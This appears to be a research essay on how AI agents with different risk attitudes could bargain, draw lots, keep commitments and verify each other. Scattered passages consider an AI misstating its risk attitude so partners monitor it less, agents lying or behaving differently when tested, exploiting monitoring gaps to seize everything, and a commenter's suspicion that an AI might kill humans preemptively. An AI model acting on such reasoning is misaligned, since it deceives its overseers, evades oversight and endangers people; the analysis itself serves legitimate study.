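Agents can also use risks that already exist. In another story from the post, Amicus is content with a modest life, while his friend Vespasian longs to live on the expensive coastal street. When they were young, they were equally likely to both end up with 10 gold or both end up with 40. They agreed that Vespasian would give Amicus some gold if they were poor, and that Amicus would give Vespasian the same amount if they were rich.

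Suppose they agree on 5 gold, Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold, and Vespasian's is the square of his.

| | Gold if poor | Gold if rich | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus without the pact | 10 | 40 | 4.74 |
| Amicus with the pact | 15 | 35 | 4.89 |
| Vespasian without the pact | 10 | 40 | 850 |
| Vespasian with the pact | 5 | 45 | 1,025 |

Each still has 25 gold on average, but Amicus's wealth varies less and Vespasian's varies more, so both gain. Vespasian is in effect selling Amicus insurance. Both would gain more from a transfer of 10 gold, which would leave Vespasian with nothing if they were poor and 50 if they were rich. His average utility would then be 1,250, and Amicus's would be 4.97.

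They must agree to the pact before they learn the outcome. Once they know they are rich, Amicus gains nothing by offering new terms, and Vespasian gets his 5 gold only if Amicus keeps his word. Unlike a coin flip for everything, the pact never requires either of them to give up all he has. Amicus hands over at most an eighth of his gold, when he can easily afford it.

### Bets on how much there is

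The same trade could work between AI systems that don't know how many resources they will have to divide. A comment on the post suggests that a highly convex agent could take a larger share if the universe turns out to have a lot of resources and give up its share if the universe has few.

Suppose that two AI systems, one with square-root utility and one with squared utility, will share either 100 or 1,000 units of computing power, with equal probability. An even split gives each system 50 or 500 units. They could instead agree that the cautious system gets all 100 units if the pool is small, and the risk-seeking system gets 550 of the 1,000 units if the pool is large. This raises the certainty equivalent from 217 to 244 units for the cautious system, and from 355 to 389 for the risk-seeking one.

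Such a bet can work if one system is more averse to variation than the other, even if neither is risk-seeking. A risk-neutral system would give up 50 units in the small pool for 51 in the large one, and the cautious system would accept. The agents need to specify how they will measure the pool, since each will benefit from a different answer.

These bets become hard to evaluate if the pool has no maximum size, for the same reason as the St. Petersburg lottery. If each doubling of the pool is half as likely as the last, an agent with k = 2 has infinite expected utility, and a bigger share of the large pools doesn't increase it. The comment raises the same worry and notes that it affects risk-neutral agents too. The problem would go away if the agents believed the pool had a maximum size.

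Some risk-seeking agents also have nothing to gain from this sort of trade. The post quotes an argument about AI systems in separate universes that might cooperate without contact. Each system that took over its own universe would spend some of its resources on the goals of systems that had failed elsewhere. An AI with convex utility would refuse if it cared only about its own universe, because it already had some chance of getting everything and would otherwise get nothing, which is the riskiest distribution possible for a given average. The post replies that the AI could still benefit if its utility depended on the total resources its versions controlled across all universes.

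The argument implies that, within one universe, an agent can't persuade an all-or-nothing attacker by offering it more risk. The agent has to offer better odds or a larger prize, as the human in the townhouse could have done.

### When the agents disagree about the odds

Agents can also bet with each other because their beliefs differ. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half, so both are risk-averse. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, so both prefer this to splitting the cake in half.

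Critch proves that such bets are unavoidable if a machine is to serve two people with different beliefs so well that no other policy would be better for one without being worse for the other. The machine must use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for them, and over time it must give more weight to the goals of whoever better predicts what it observes.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Their gains also depend on who is right. If the cake looks red 90% of the time, Alice gets 27 on average and Bob gets 3. Their utilities add up to 30 whatever the true odds are, compared with 40 if they had split the cake. Amicus and Vespasian's pact is different because they agree about the odds, so both can really expect to benefit.

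### Lotteries in automated negotiation

Agents may also want to draw lots when they cannot divide a prize. Fearon considers whether indivisible prizes, such as a throne, could cause war, but thinks that states could in principle take turns or choose at random. He mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided destructive wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Such arrangements may still be unworkable in practice. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon thinks that alternating kings would have broken too many conventions. Powell (2006), in *War as a commitment problem*, argues that indivisibility doesn't explain war by itself, since a draw with the same odds as war would avoid the damage of fighting, and that the difficulty is getting both sides to commit to the draw.

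AI researchers proposed lotteries for software agents in the 1990s. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes agents that move blocks around a table. Picking up or putting down a block takes one unit of effort, and a joint plan may give one agent more work than the other. In a mixed joint plan, the agents use a lottery to decide who takes which role.

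In one example, a plan that achieves both agents' goals has one role that costs 6 and another that costs 2. The first agent values its goal at 3, and the second values its own at 6. Without a lottery, the first agent would have to take the role that costs 2, leaving the second with no gain. Instead, they agree that the first agent will take that role with probability 7/8, which gives each an expected gain of 1/2.

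If the agents' goals conflict, they can flip a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that Nash's rule always selects a fair coin, however much each agent values its goal, unless the starting position already satisfies one of the goals. The agents can also agree that the loser will help the winner. Suppose each agent values its goal at 10 units of effort and could achieve it with 8 units alone, or with 2 units from each agent if they work together. If they flip a coin and the winner works alone, each agent gains 1 on average. If the loser helps, the winner gains 8 and the loser loses 2, so each gains 3 on average. That is more than the 2 each would have gained with no rival.

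In another example, the agents choose to gamble although they could both achieve their goals for certain. Each goal is worth 26, but to achieve both, each agent would spend 24 on average and gain only 2. If they instead spend 4 each on the work that both goals require and then flip a coin, the winner can finish alone by spending another 10. The winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, an average gain of 4. These agents maximise their average gain, so their choice to gamble does not show that they are risk-seeking.

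An agent can sometimes improve its odds by lying. In one case, an agent understated the effort its goal required. Under Nash's rule, this raised its chance of winning the coin flip from 1/2 to 4/7, and its expected gain from 2 to about 2.6. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers will build their agents to keep public commitments, with enforcement if necessary. Without that assumption, an agent that lost the coin flip could refuse to help the winner and save 2 units of effort.

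## Commitments that hold after the outcome is known

Two agents can both expect to gain from flipping a coin for the whole stock, but once the coin lands, the loser has a reason to break the agreement. Suppose both agents have k = 2, and a fight at even odds would destroy 10% of the stock. Before the flip, both prefer the coin to a fight. Afterward, the loser gets nothing if it keeps its word, while a fight still offers an expected utility of about 0.41. If both agents foresee this, they have no reason to flip the coin.

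The winner could offer the loser part of the stock in return for peace. But a risk-seeking loser (k = 2) would want at least 64% of it, compared with 45% for a risk-neutral loser and about 23% for a risk-averse one (k = 1/2). Risk-seeking agents, which most need a lottery, are therefore also the hardest to hold to its result.

The commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* who raised this problem allowed one exception. Under timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if its choice also determined what others had predicted it would do. Such an agent might honour the result of a draw it lost, because nobody would have agreed to a draw with an agent that wouldn't. The commenter noted that this works only if the other side can reliably predict the agent's behaviour.

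### Escrow, enforcers and smaller draws

If the agents cannot trust each other to pay, they can put their resources in escrow with a holder that neither controls. After the draw, the holder releases everything to the winner. The loser no longer has to decide whether to pay, but it could still attack if it had kept the means to do so. Money is easy to deposit, but knowledge of the other agent's weak points is not, because an agent can keep a copy. Depositing is also risky, since an agent that goes first is defenceless until the other follows, so the agents may have to deposit in small alternating steps.

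Escrowing a deposit that the loser gets back if it stays peaceful is not enough to prevent a fight when k = 2. Suppose a loser that attacks forfeits its deposit and then fights for the rest of the stock on the same terms as before. The deposit would have to be worth 39% of the stock to prevent an attack. But a draw in which the winner gets 61% and the loser 39% has a utility of only 0.26, so both agents would rather fight at the outset.

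A third party could instead protect the winner of the draw. If it cut the loser's chance of winning a fight from 50% to 1%, a loser with nothing would still attack, because a 1% chance is better than none. To keep the peace, the loser would need a consolation prize of 0.9% of the stock if it were risk-neutral, 9% if k = 2, and 57% if k = 10. But two agents with k = 10 would rather fight at the outset than hold a random draw that leaves the loser more than about 10%. To deter the loser with a prize that small, the third party would have to cut its chance of winning to about one in 3.5 billion.

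The third party must also be strong enough to stop the loser, and must not be tempted to take the prize itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein left enforcement to the designers of their software agents, which is reasonable when the designers can switch the agents off. It is harder to say who would enforce a bargain between AI systems that nobody controls, or a human promise to pay an AI system for its cooperation.

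Without an enforcer, the agents could replace one large draw with many small ones, because an agent will pay a small debt if it would lose more by refusing. If A and B also trade with each other, and each would lose trade worth 5% of the stock by defaulting, either can be trusted with a debt of up to 5% of the stock, at least while most of that trade still lies ahead, but not with a debt of half the stock.

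Many small draws make the total less variable, however, so a risk-seeking agent values them less than one large draw. One flip for everything is worth 71% of the stock to an agent with k = 2. Two flips for half the stock each are worth 61%, less than the 64% that a fight destroying 10% of the stock would be worth. Ten flips for a tenth each are worth 52%. For an agent with k = 1/2, the value rises from 25% for one flip to 36% for two and 49% for ten.

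The agents could recreate the large gamble by continuing to flip until one of them owned everything. If each held half the stock and staked 5% of the total on each flip, this would take 100 flips on average. But the losing agent would eventually have almost nothing left, and the original problem would return.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents may have another option, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004 and called program equilibrium. Each agent writes a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

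The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is therefore better for each agent whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose each agent submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each agent loses 1. If A rewrites its program to defect, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects too and A loses 2. Neither agent can gain by changing its program.

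A similar program could enforce the result of a draw. Each agent gives a program control of its resources. If the two programs are identical, they hold the draw and the loser's program transfers everything to the winner. If they differ, they don't hold the draw. An agent that deletes the instruction to pay therefore loses its chance of winning before it can know the result.

This only works if neither agent can stop its program after the draw, and if the code on display is the code that is running. Comparing texts is fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ by a single space would fail to cooperate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that agents may be able to test each other's code when they cannot understand it. For instance, B could run a copy of A's program with a losing result as input and check whether it paid. A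 program that could distinguish the test from the real draw might still pay only in the test. Hammond and colleagues write that mutual transparency of this kind has yet to find practical applications.

### When power is about to shift

Even without a lottery, agents can have trouble keeping an agreement if one of them is growing stronger. Fearon traced preventive wars to this problem. A state attacks a rising rival because the rival cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has the power to demand better ones.

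Suppose A and B, both risk-neutral, will divide one unit of resources this year and another next year. A has an 80% chance of winning a fight this year, but only a 30% chance next year. A fight destroys 10% of whatever remains to be divided, and the winner takes the rest. If A attacks now, it gets 1.44 units on average. If A waits, B can let it have this year's whole unit, but next year B will give it no more than the 0.27 units A would expect from a fight then. Waiting therefore gives A at most 1.27 units, so it attacks.

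Both would be better off if A got this year's unit and half of next year's. A would have 1.5 units instead of 1.44, and B would have 0.5 instead of 0.36. B would promise this, but next year it would have no reason to give A half. In *War as a commitment problem*, Powell argues that the side that is weaker now is certain to want to break such a promise if the shift in power is large and rapid enough. In the example, if A's chance of winning next year were 50% instead of 30%, waiting would give it 1.45 units, so it would not attack.

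A's attitude to risk also matters. If its utility depends on its total over the two years, and it again expects a 30% chance next year, it will attack this year if its chance of winning is above 83% with k = 1/2, 71% with k = 1, or 55% with k = 2. A cautious A (k = 1/2) would keep the peace at 80%, but even it would attack if it were nearly sure to win. One commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suspected that some risk-averse AI systems would kill all humans as soon as they could do so reliably, because humans left alive might later build something like the vacuum decay bomb.

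Hammond and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis from historians, that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War and that Russia might have prevented the war if it could have bound itself not to expand its influence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds.

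Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that are a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A draw for most of the world's resources would have the same effect, because a winner that holds 91% and owes the loser a consolation prize of 9% may be able to take the 9% as well. Both sides therefore need some assurance about how the other will behave after the draw.

### Contracts between learning agents

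In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested whether AI agents trained by reinforcement learning will use binding agreements when given the option. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. After signing, the agents can still take any action, but the payments follow automatically.

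In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a contract might require a defector to pay the other agent 1.5. Against a cooperator, an agent would then lose 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Against a defector, it would lose 2 by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. Cooperation is now the best choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents want to sign because they would each lose 2 without the contract.

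Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in any game where the agents can see everything that happens, contracts like this lead to the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats, provided the range of available contracts is wide enough. However, the proposer gets all the gain, since the others will sign as long as they are no worse off. The result can fail if more than one agent can propose contracts.

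The researchers tested the method in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but they earn nothing for cleaning it. The contracts let them pay each other for each piece of waste removed. In another game, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 in reward for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance could pay the cars to let it through.

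Agents with contracts nearly always earned more in total than agents trained separately or agents that could only give each other gifts. In the three more complex games, they also did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents, except in one two-agent game where the agents rarely got in each other's way and so had little need for a contract. The agents with contracts first trained under random ones, so that they learned how to act under each before choosing between them. Without this step, they often did worse in the complex games.

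Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, used commitments to actions instead of payments. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals, but if any agent declines, they all choose freely. Each agent learns to account for how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit.

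In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When there was no joint commitment, they learned to defect. They also learned to reject the plan if the other agent proposed to defect while they cooperated, so an agent that always proposed defection could not exploit them.

Another game from Zhu and colleagues is closer to a draw for an indivisible prize. In each round, one agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No agent would commit to this for a single round, and without commitments both end up with zero. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round. If the agent that gained first could withdraw, it would have no reason to repay the other.

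The method also worked in a game with up to ten agents, in which each could contribute to a shared fund or benefit from the others' contributions. Agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. Training for this game penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement, which gave the agents some help finding fair terms.

The two studies disagree about how well contracts work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Christoffersen and colleagues found full cooperation with two, four and eight agents, but when Zhu and colleagues ran the same method, the agents soon settled on defection. Zhu and colleagues attribute the defection to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues had chosen a suitable type of contract for each game, and they acknowledge that doing so would be difficult in more realistic settings.

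In both studies, the environment also enforced every agreement, so neither shows what happens when a loser refuses to pay. The contracts could always reduce an agent's reward further, whereas an agent that has just lost everything in a draw cannot pay a fine. Both teams trained their agents to maximise average reward, so the results don't show how risk-seeking agents would behave.

### The cost of being able to commit

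An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can usually bind itself to carry out a threat too. Hammond and colleagues therefore call credible commitment a "dual-use" ability. Ransomware, for example, is more profitable if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. Some proposals, such as giving an agent a surrogate goal for others to threaten, are meant to make threats less harmful, but they do not remove the reason to make them.

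Commitments can also be dangerous if they rest on a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Such a system deters attacks because it is hard to override, which also makes it hard to stop if a false alarm triggers it. Human operators don't always prevent such mistakes. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board, although its operators had one minute to intervene. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping humans involved in the most dangerous decisions and developing commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

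Another danger is that two agents may make incompatible commitments. Suppose each can commit to taking 90% of the stock or remain willing to yield. An agent that commits alone gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. If both yield, they get 0.5 each, and if both commit, they fight and get nothing. An agent does best to commit if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will commit.

If they must choose at the same time and have no way to coordinate, each may commit with some probability q. Neither can gain by changing its own probability when committing and yielding have the same expected utility:

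(1 − q) × 0.9^k = q × 0.1^k + (1 − q) × 0.5^k.

This gives q/(1 − q) = 9^k − 5^k. The chance of a clash is q².

| Exponent k | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Certainty equivalent for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 98% | 97% | 12% |

Risk-seeking agents clash often because yielding is worth so little to them. With k = 2, a tenth of the stock has a utility of only 0.01, so an agent will commit even if the other is unlikely to yield. Smaller demands make clashes less likely. If a lone committer took 70% and left 30%, the chance of a clash would fall to 4%, 16% and 53% for the three exponents.

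The agents could also flip a coin to decide which of them commits. For an agent with k = 2, this is worth as much as a certain 64% of the stock, which is more than an even split. The loser has a reason to comply as long as it believes the winner has committed, because yielding gets it a tenth of the stock while committing as well gets it nothing.

### Commitment races and proposed solutions

The agents have more reason to commit quickly if each can see what the other has already done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will make threats that it expects to work, and will usually give in to credible threats from others. Whichever agent commits first can therefore dictate terms to the other. Committing first here means committing before learning what the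 other has committed to, regardless of clock time, so merely thinking about the other agent can be a disadvantage.

Kokotajlo worries that this pressure makes agents commit before they have thought carefully. He imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to resist and severely punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, while the other applies the same test using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. If one agent is risk-neutral and the other has square-root utility, the two solutions differ by only about 5% of the stock, yet the agents could destroy everything over that difference.

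Kokotajlo expects some readers to object that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI system could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. He argues that the stakes justify more work on the problem, but does not claim that disaster is likely.

One reply is that a sensible agent would sometimes refuse an unfair demand. If the other side demands $6 out of $10 and the agent considers $5 fair, the agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in less than $5 on average, so there is no point in making it, however early the other side committed to it.

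But this calculation assumes that the other side is risk-neutral. In the running model, the agent must agree with a probability below (5/6)^k to make the demand unprofitable. This threshold is 91% for k = 1/2, 69% for k = 2 and 16% for k = 10. An agent that agreed with probability 5/6 against an opponent with k = 2 would still make the demand profitable, so the agent has to know its opponent's attitude to risk to choose the right probability. The opponent may also have committed to its demand without knowing how the agent would respond, in which case refusing leads to a fight that benefits neither of them.

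*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an advanced AI system need not rush to commit, because it could refuse to examine another agent's commitments until it had carefully chosen its own. Both sides would then be choosing blind, so each would have reason to demand about half. The author soon noticed a possible flaw. Yielding may still be the better choice against an agent that committed without considering whether others would yield, and if so, committing thoughtlessly could be a winning strategy.

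The author still thought that graded punishments could keep small disagreements from becoming disasters. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percent for every percent by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so their mistake destroys 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

The same rule leaves much less for agents that make larger demands. If each demanded 60% of the pie, each would end up with 20%, and if each demanded two thirds or more, they would destroy all of it. Two agents with k = 2 would each want 71% to give up an even chance of winning everything, so committing to those demands would leave both with nothing.

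## Verifying capabilities, preferences and compliance

Most of the bargains described so far depend on facts that one agent knows and the other may not. An agent may want to verify four things: what the other side could win by force, what it wants and how it values gambles, whether a random draw was fair, and whether the other side keeps the terms. Verifying one of these may not help with the others. For example, B could count all of A's weapons without knowing what odds of success would lead A to use them.

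### Hidden strength

Rational agents may fight even when both would prefer a settlement. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists private information as one cause and applies the argument to AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. An agent that doesn't know how strong its opponent is may do best to make a low offer and risk a fight.

Suppose A makes B a single offer of a fixed split, and a fight would destroy 20% of the stock. B is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance. If both agents are risk-neutral, a weak B will accept any offer of at least 16% of the stock, and a strong B any offer of at least 48%. A can offer 48% and keep 52% for certain. If it offers 16%, it keeps 84% when B is weak, but a strong B will fight, which leaves A with 32% on average. The low offer is better for A if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below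 62%. If A makes the low offer and B is strong, they fight, although both would have preferred a split that gave B 55%.

That cutoff falls to 35% if A has k = 1/2 and rises to 97% if A has k = 2, so a risk-seeking A will make the low offer unless it is almost certain that B is strong. If A can offer B a 16% or 48% chance of winning the whole stock instead of a fixed share, the cutoff for k = 2 drops to 55%, because the safe offer is more attractive to A when it doesn't split the stock.

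The fight becomes unnecessary if B can prove its strength. A strong B shows A its forces and gets a little over 48%. A weak B would rather say nothing, but A can then infer that it is weak. With many levels of strength, the strongest type discloses first, which gives the next strongest a reason to disclose, and so on down to the weakest. Under the right conditions, A therefore learns B's strength as long as B is able to prove it. Economists call this unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the result to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

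### Why an agent might refuse inspection

Unraveling can fail if an inspection reveals too much. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would also learn where it is. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack while it has to guess.

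In the earlier example, a strong B gets 48% of the stock on average by fighting. If a sneak attack would take 10% of the stock from it, it would end up with only about 38% by admitting inspectors, so it refuses. A can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness, but if A still thinks B is probably weak, it makes the low offer and a strong B fights.

An agent may also refuse to disclose information because its opponent would use it to drive a harder bargain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a party that revealed everything would get terms no better than no deal. In the example, this happens to a weak B, which gets 16% if A knows its strength but 48% if A thinks it is probably strong. Disclosure may also be expensive, or an agent may have no way to prove what it knows, in which case its silence shows little about its strength.

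One solution is for B to reveal its strength and its weak point only if A has already committed to leaving the weak point alone and to offering a share, or odds in a draw, that matches B's strength. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent submits a device that decides what to reveal and how to act, depending on the other agents' devices. If all the devices are the agreed ones, they share their agents' information and carry out the agreement. If one agent submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to it and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could secure while being punished, including every such outcome that wastes nothing.

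They also show how programs that simulate each other could do this, extending program equilibrium to agents with secrets. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, which leaves it slightly exploitable. If that probability is 1%, an agent that deviates can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

An AI agent that shows its code may give away its secrets before the other side has revealed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what both agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete everything inside.

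They acknowledge that no current AI system has the transparency this requires. Clifton adds that an agent might fall dangerously behind its rivals in the time it takes to build more transparent successors. AI systems might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another, he notes. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers information failures especially likely between AI systems and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

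### Pretending to be bolder

An agent can also gain by misstating its attitude to risk. If A is risk-neutral and B has exponent k = 1/2, B gets a third of the stock under Nash's rule by reporting k truthfully and half by passing for risk-neutral. B's share rises with the exponent it claims, whatever A claims, so each agent does best to claim the highest exponent allowed.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) showed that if agents can claim only risk-averse or risk-neutral utility functions, both will claim to be risk-neutral and they will divide the stock evenly. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) points out that this favours the more risk-averse agent, which has more room to lie.

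Gómez then lets the agents claim to be risk-seeking. If their claims leave no suitable fixed split, a coin toss decides who gets everything. The risk-neutral A and the square-root B could settle on any split that gives B between 25% and 50%, since both like it at least as much as the coin toss.

Whichever agent commits to a claim first can choose the split within this range. For instance, A could claim the convex utility function 1 − √(1 − x), under which three quarters of the stock is half as good as all of it. B's best reply is then to accept a quarter, which it values the same as the coin toss.

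An agent can sometimes gain by appearing more cautious than it is, rather than bolder. When agents draw lots for a prize that a fight would damage, for example, Nash's rule gives worse odds to the more risk-seeking agent. An AI system would also gain by appearing more cautious if it hoped its partners would monitor it less closely.

### Reading weights and testing copies

The weights of a neural network contain no explicit utility formula, so an inspector cannot look up the exponent that sets the agent's attitude to risk. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated, and attitudes to risk may be just as hard to read. Zhu and colleagues note that revealing source code may also be impractical for agents.

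Inspectors with access to the weights can still run a copy of the agent and offer it thousands of gambles. If the agent has utility r^k and no other resources, its certainty equivalent for one gamble determines k. But this estimate may not predict its choices on the long shots that the Rethink Priorities benchmark left out, or on prizes larger than the inspectors could credibly offer.

Inspectors can also miss rare behaviour. If a copy passes up 3,000 chances to cheat, the inspectors can be 95% confident only that it cheats less than about once in 1,000 such chances, provided it can't tell that they are testing it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that experiments in which language-model agents could read each other's programs have found both cooperation and deception.

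### A coin flip without trust

Before two agents agree to a random draw, each must be sure that the other can't rig it. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin to decide who gets the car. If Alice flips the coin and tells Bob the result, he has no reason to believe her.

Cryptography offers a substitute for a sealed envelope. A cryptographic commitment is a coded message that hides a value until the sender reveals it and prevents the sender from changing it. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, gives the protocol in a simple form:

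1. Alice secretly picks 0 or 1 at random and sends Bob a commitment to it.
2. Bob picks 0 or 1 at random and sends it to Alice openly.
3. Alice reveals her number, along with the information Bob needs to check it against the commitment.
4. Bob checks it. If the two numbers are the same, Alice gets the car, and if they differ, Bob does.

Bob has to choose before he can read Alice's number, and Alice can't change hers after seeing his. The result is therefore fair as long as at least one of them chooses at random. The same method works for unequal odds. To give Alice a 26% chance of winning, each picks a number from 0 to 99. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits, and Alice wins if the result is below 26.

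In Blum's original version, Alice couldn't cheat unless she could find the two prime factors of a 160-digit number. If she had a secret method for factoring, she could wait for Bob's guess and then make it wrong every time. Blum did not expect the factors to stay hidden for more than five years, so he set a five-year limit on disputes. Agents that differ greatly in mathematical ability would have to be careful about which commitments they trust.

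Alice can also spoil the flip by refusing to reveal her number. After the second step, she knows who has won but Bob doesn't. If they start again whenever she refuses, she can refuse each time she loses until she wins. Even one restart raises her chance of winning from 50% to 75%.

The simplest remedy is to treat a refusal as a loss. Alice then gains nothing by stopping, and Bob has no reason to stop before the second step because he doesn't yet know the result. This rule works only if everyone can tell who stopped. If Bob could block Alice's last message, he could claim she had refused to send it. Blum had the parties sign their messages so a judge could establish what they had sent and force them to finish.

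Without a judge, the parties can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015) considers protocols in which the honest party must get a result even if the other quits. Richard Cleve had proved in 1986 that with r rounds of messages, a cheater can always shift the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2). Moran and colleagues found a protocol that limits the shift to roughly 1/(4r). The result becomes known in a secretly chosen round. Quitting before that round doesn't help the cheater, who has learned nothing yet, and quitting afterwards is too late to change the result.

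With 100 rounds, the cheater could shift the odds by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If two agents with k = 2 faced an even fight that would destroy 10% of the stock, each would accept any chance of winning above 40.5% instead of fighting, so the shift would hardly matter to them.

### Small gaps in monitoring

Suppose an agreement gives A half the stock, and B can monitor almost everything A does. A could use the gap in monitoring either to steal another 1% of the stock for certain or to take a 2% chance of seizing B's half. If A keeps its own half either way, both options gain it 1% of the stock on average. An agent with k = 1/2 would rather steal the 1%. For an agent with k = 2, the gamble adds about 1.5 times as much utility as the theft, and for one with k = 10, it adds 93 times as much. If B judges the gap by its expected loss, it will overlook that a risk-seeking partner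 is more likely to use the gap to try to take everything.

If a failed attempt would also cost A its own half, the danger of a gap depends on A's attitude to risk. With k = 2, A will ignore a 2% chance of success because it needs at least 25%. With k = 10, it will take any chance above about 0.1%, so reducing the gap from 2% to 1% would not change its behaviour.

Proposals for international agreements on AI try to narrow such gaps by combining several kinds of checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to limit their AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. It describes six layers of verification and considers how to combine methods so they cover each other's weak points.

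If three checks each miss 10% of violations independently, 0.1% of violations will escape all three. That is still slightly too many to deter the agent with k = 10, which will cheat for a one in 1,024 chance of escaping detection. If the checks share a weakness, such as a hidden backdoor in the computer chips they all rely on, as many as 10% of violations could still escape.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks: locating the computers used for AI, verifying that known computers aren't running a large training job, and verifying that the results of model evaluations are authentic. A failure at the first task can undermine the second, because inspectors can't check a data centre they don't know about.

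### Trusted hardware, proofs and logs

Researchers have begun to build monitoring tools for AI agents themselves. Many of these rely on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or change. Through remote attestation, the hardware can send another party cryptographic evidence of which code it is running. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a prototype whose attestations cover the language model, the agent's code and policy, and the user's input. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol in which two agents attest to each other before they interact, either directly or through an intermediary.

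Attestation would make tests on copies more useful. If B has tested a copy of A's model, attestation could show that A is running that same model. Credentials alone can't show this. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent may hold valid credentials while running a compromised model. But attestation only identifies the model and doesn't reveal its preferences or attitude to risk, so B's knowledge of these still depends on the quality of the tests.

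The protected area also usually excludes the external tools and storage an agent uses, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) note in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of six hardware platforms. They find no established system that protects an agent from end to end. Purely cryptographic methods of private computation offer stronger guarantees but are typically 100 to 10,000 times slower.

An agent can prove simpler facts much faster. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. A proof about a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1 millisecond to check. An agent might use a similar proof to show that it controls more than a certain amount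 of computing power without revealing where it is. Clifton observes that unraveling can work again if an agent can disclose its strength without disclosing its weak point.

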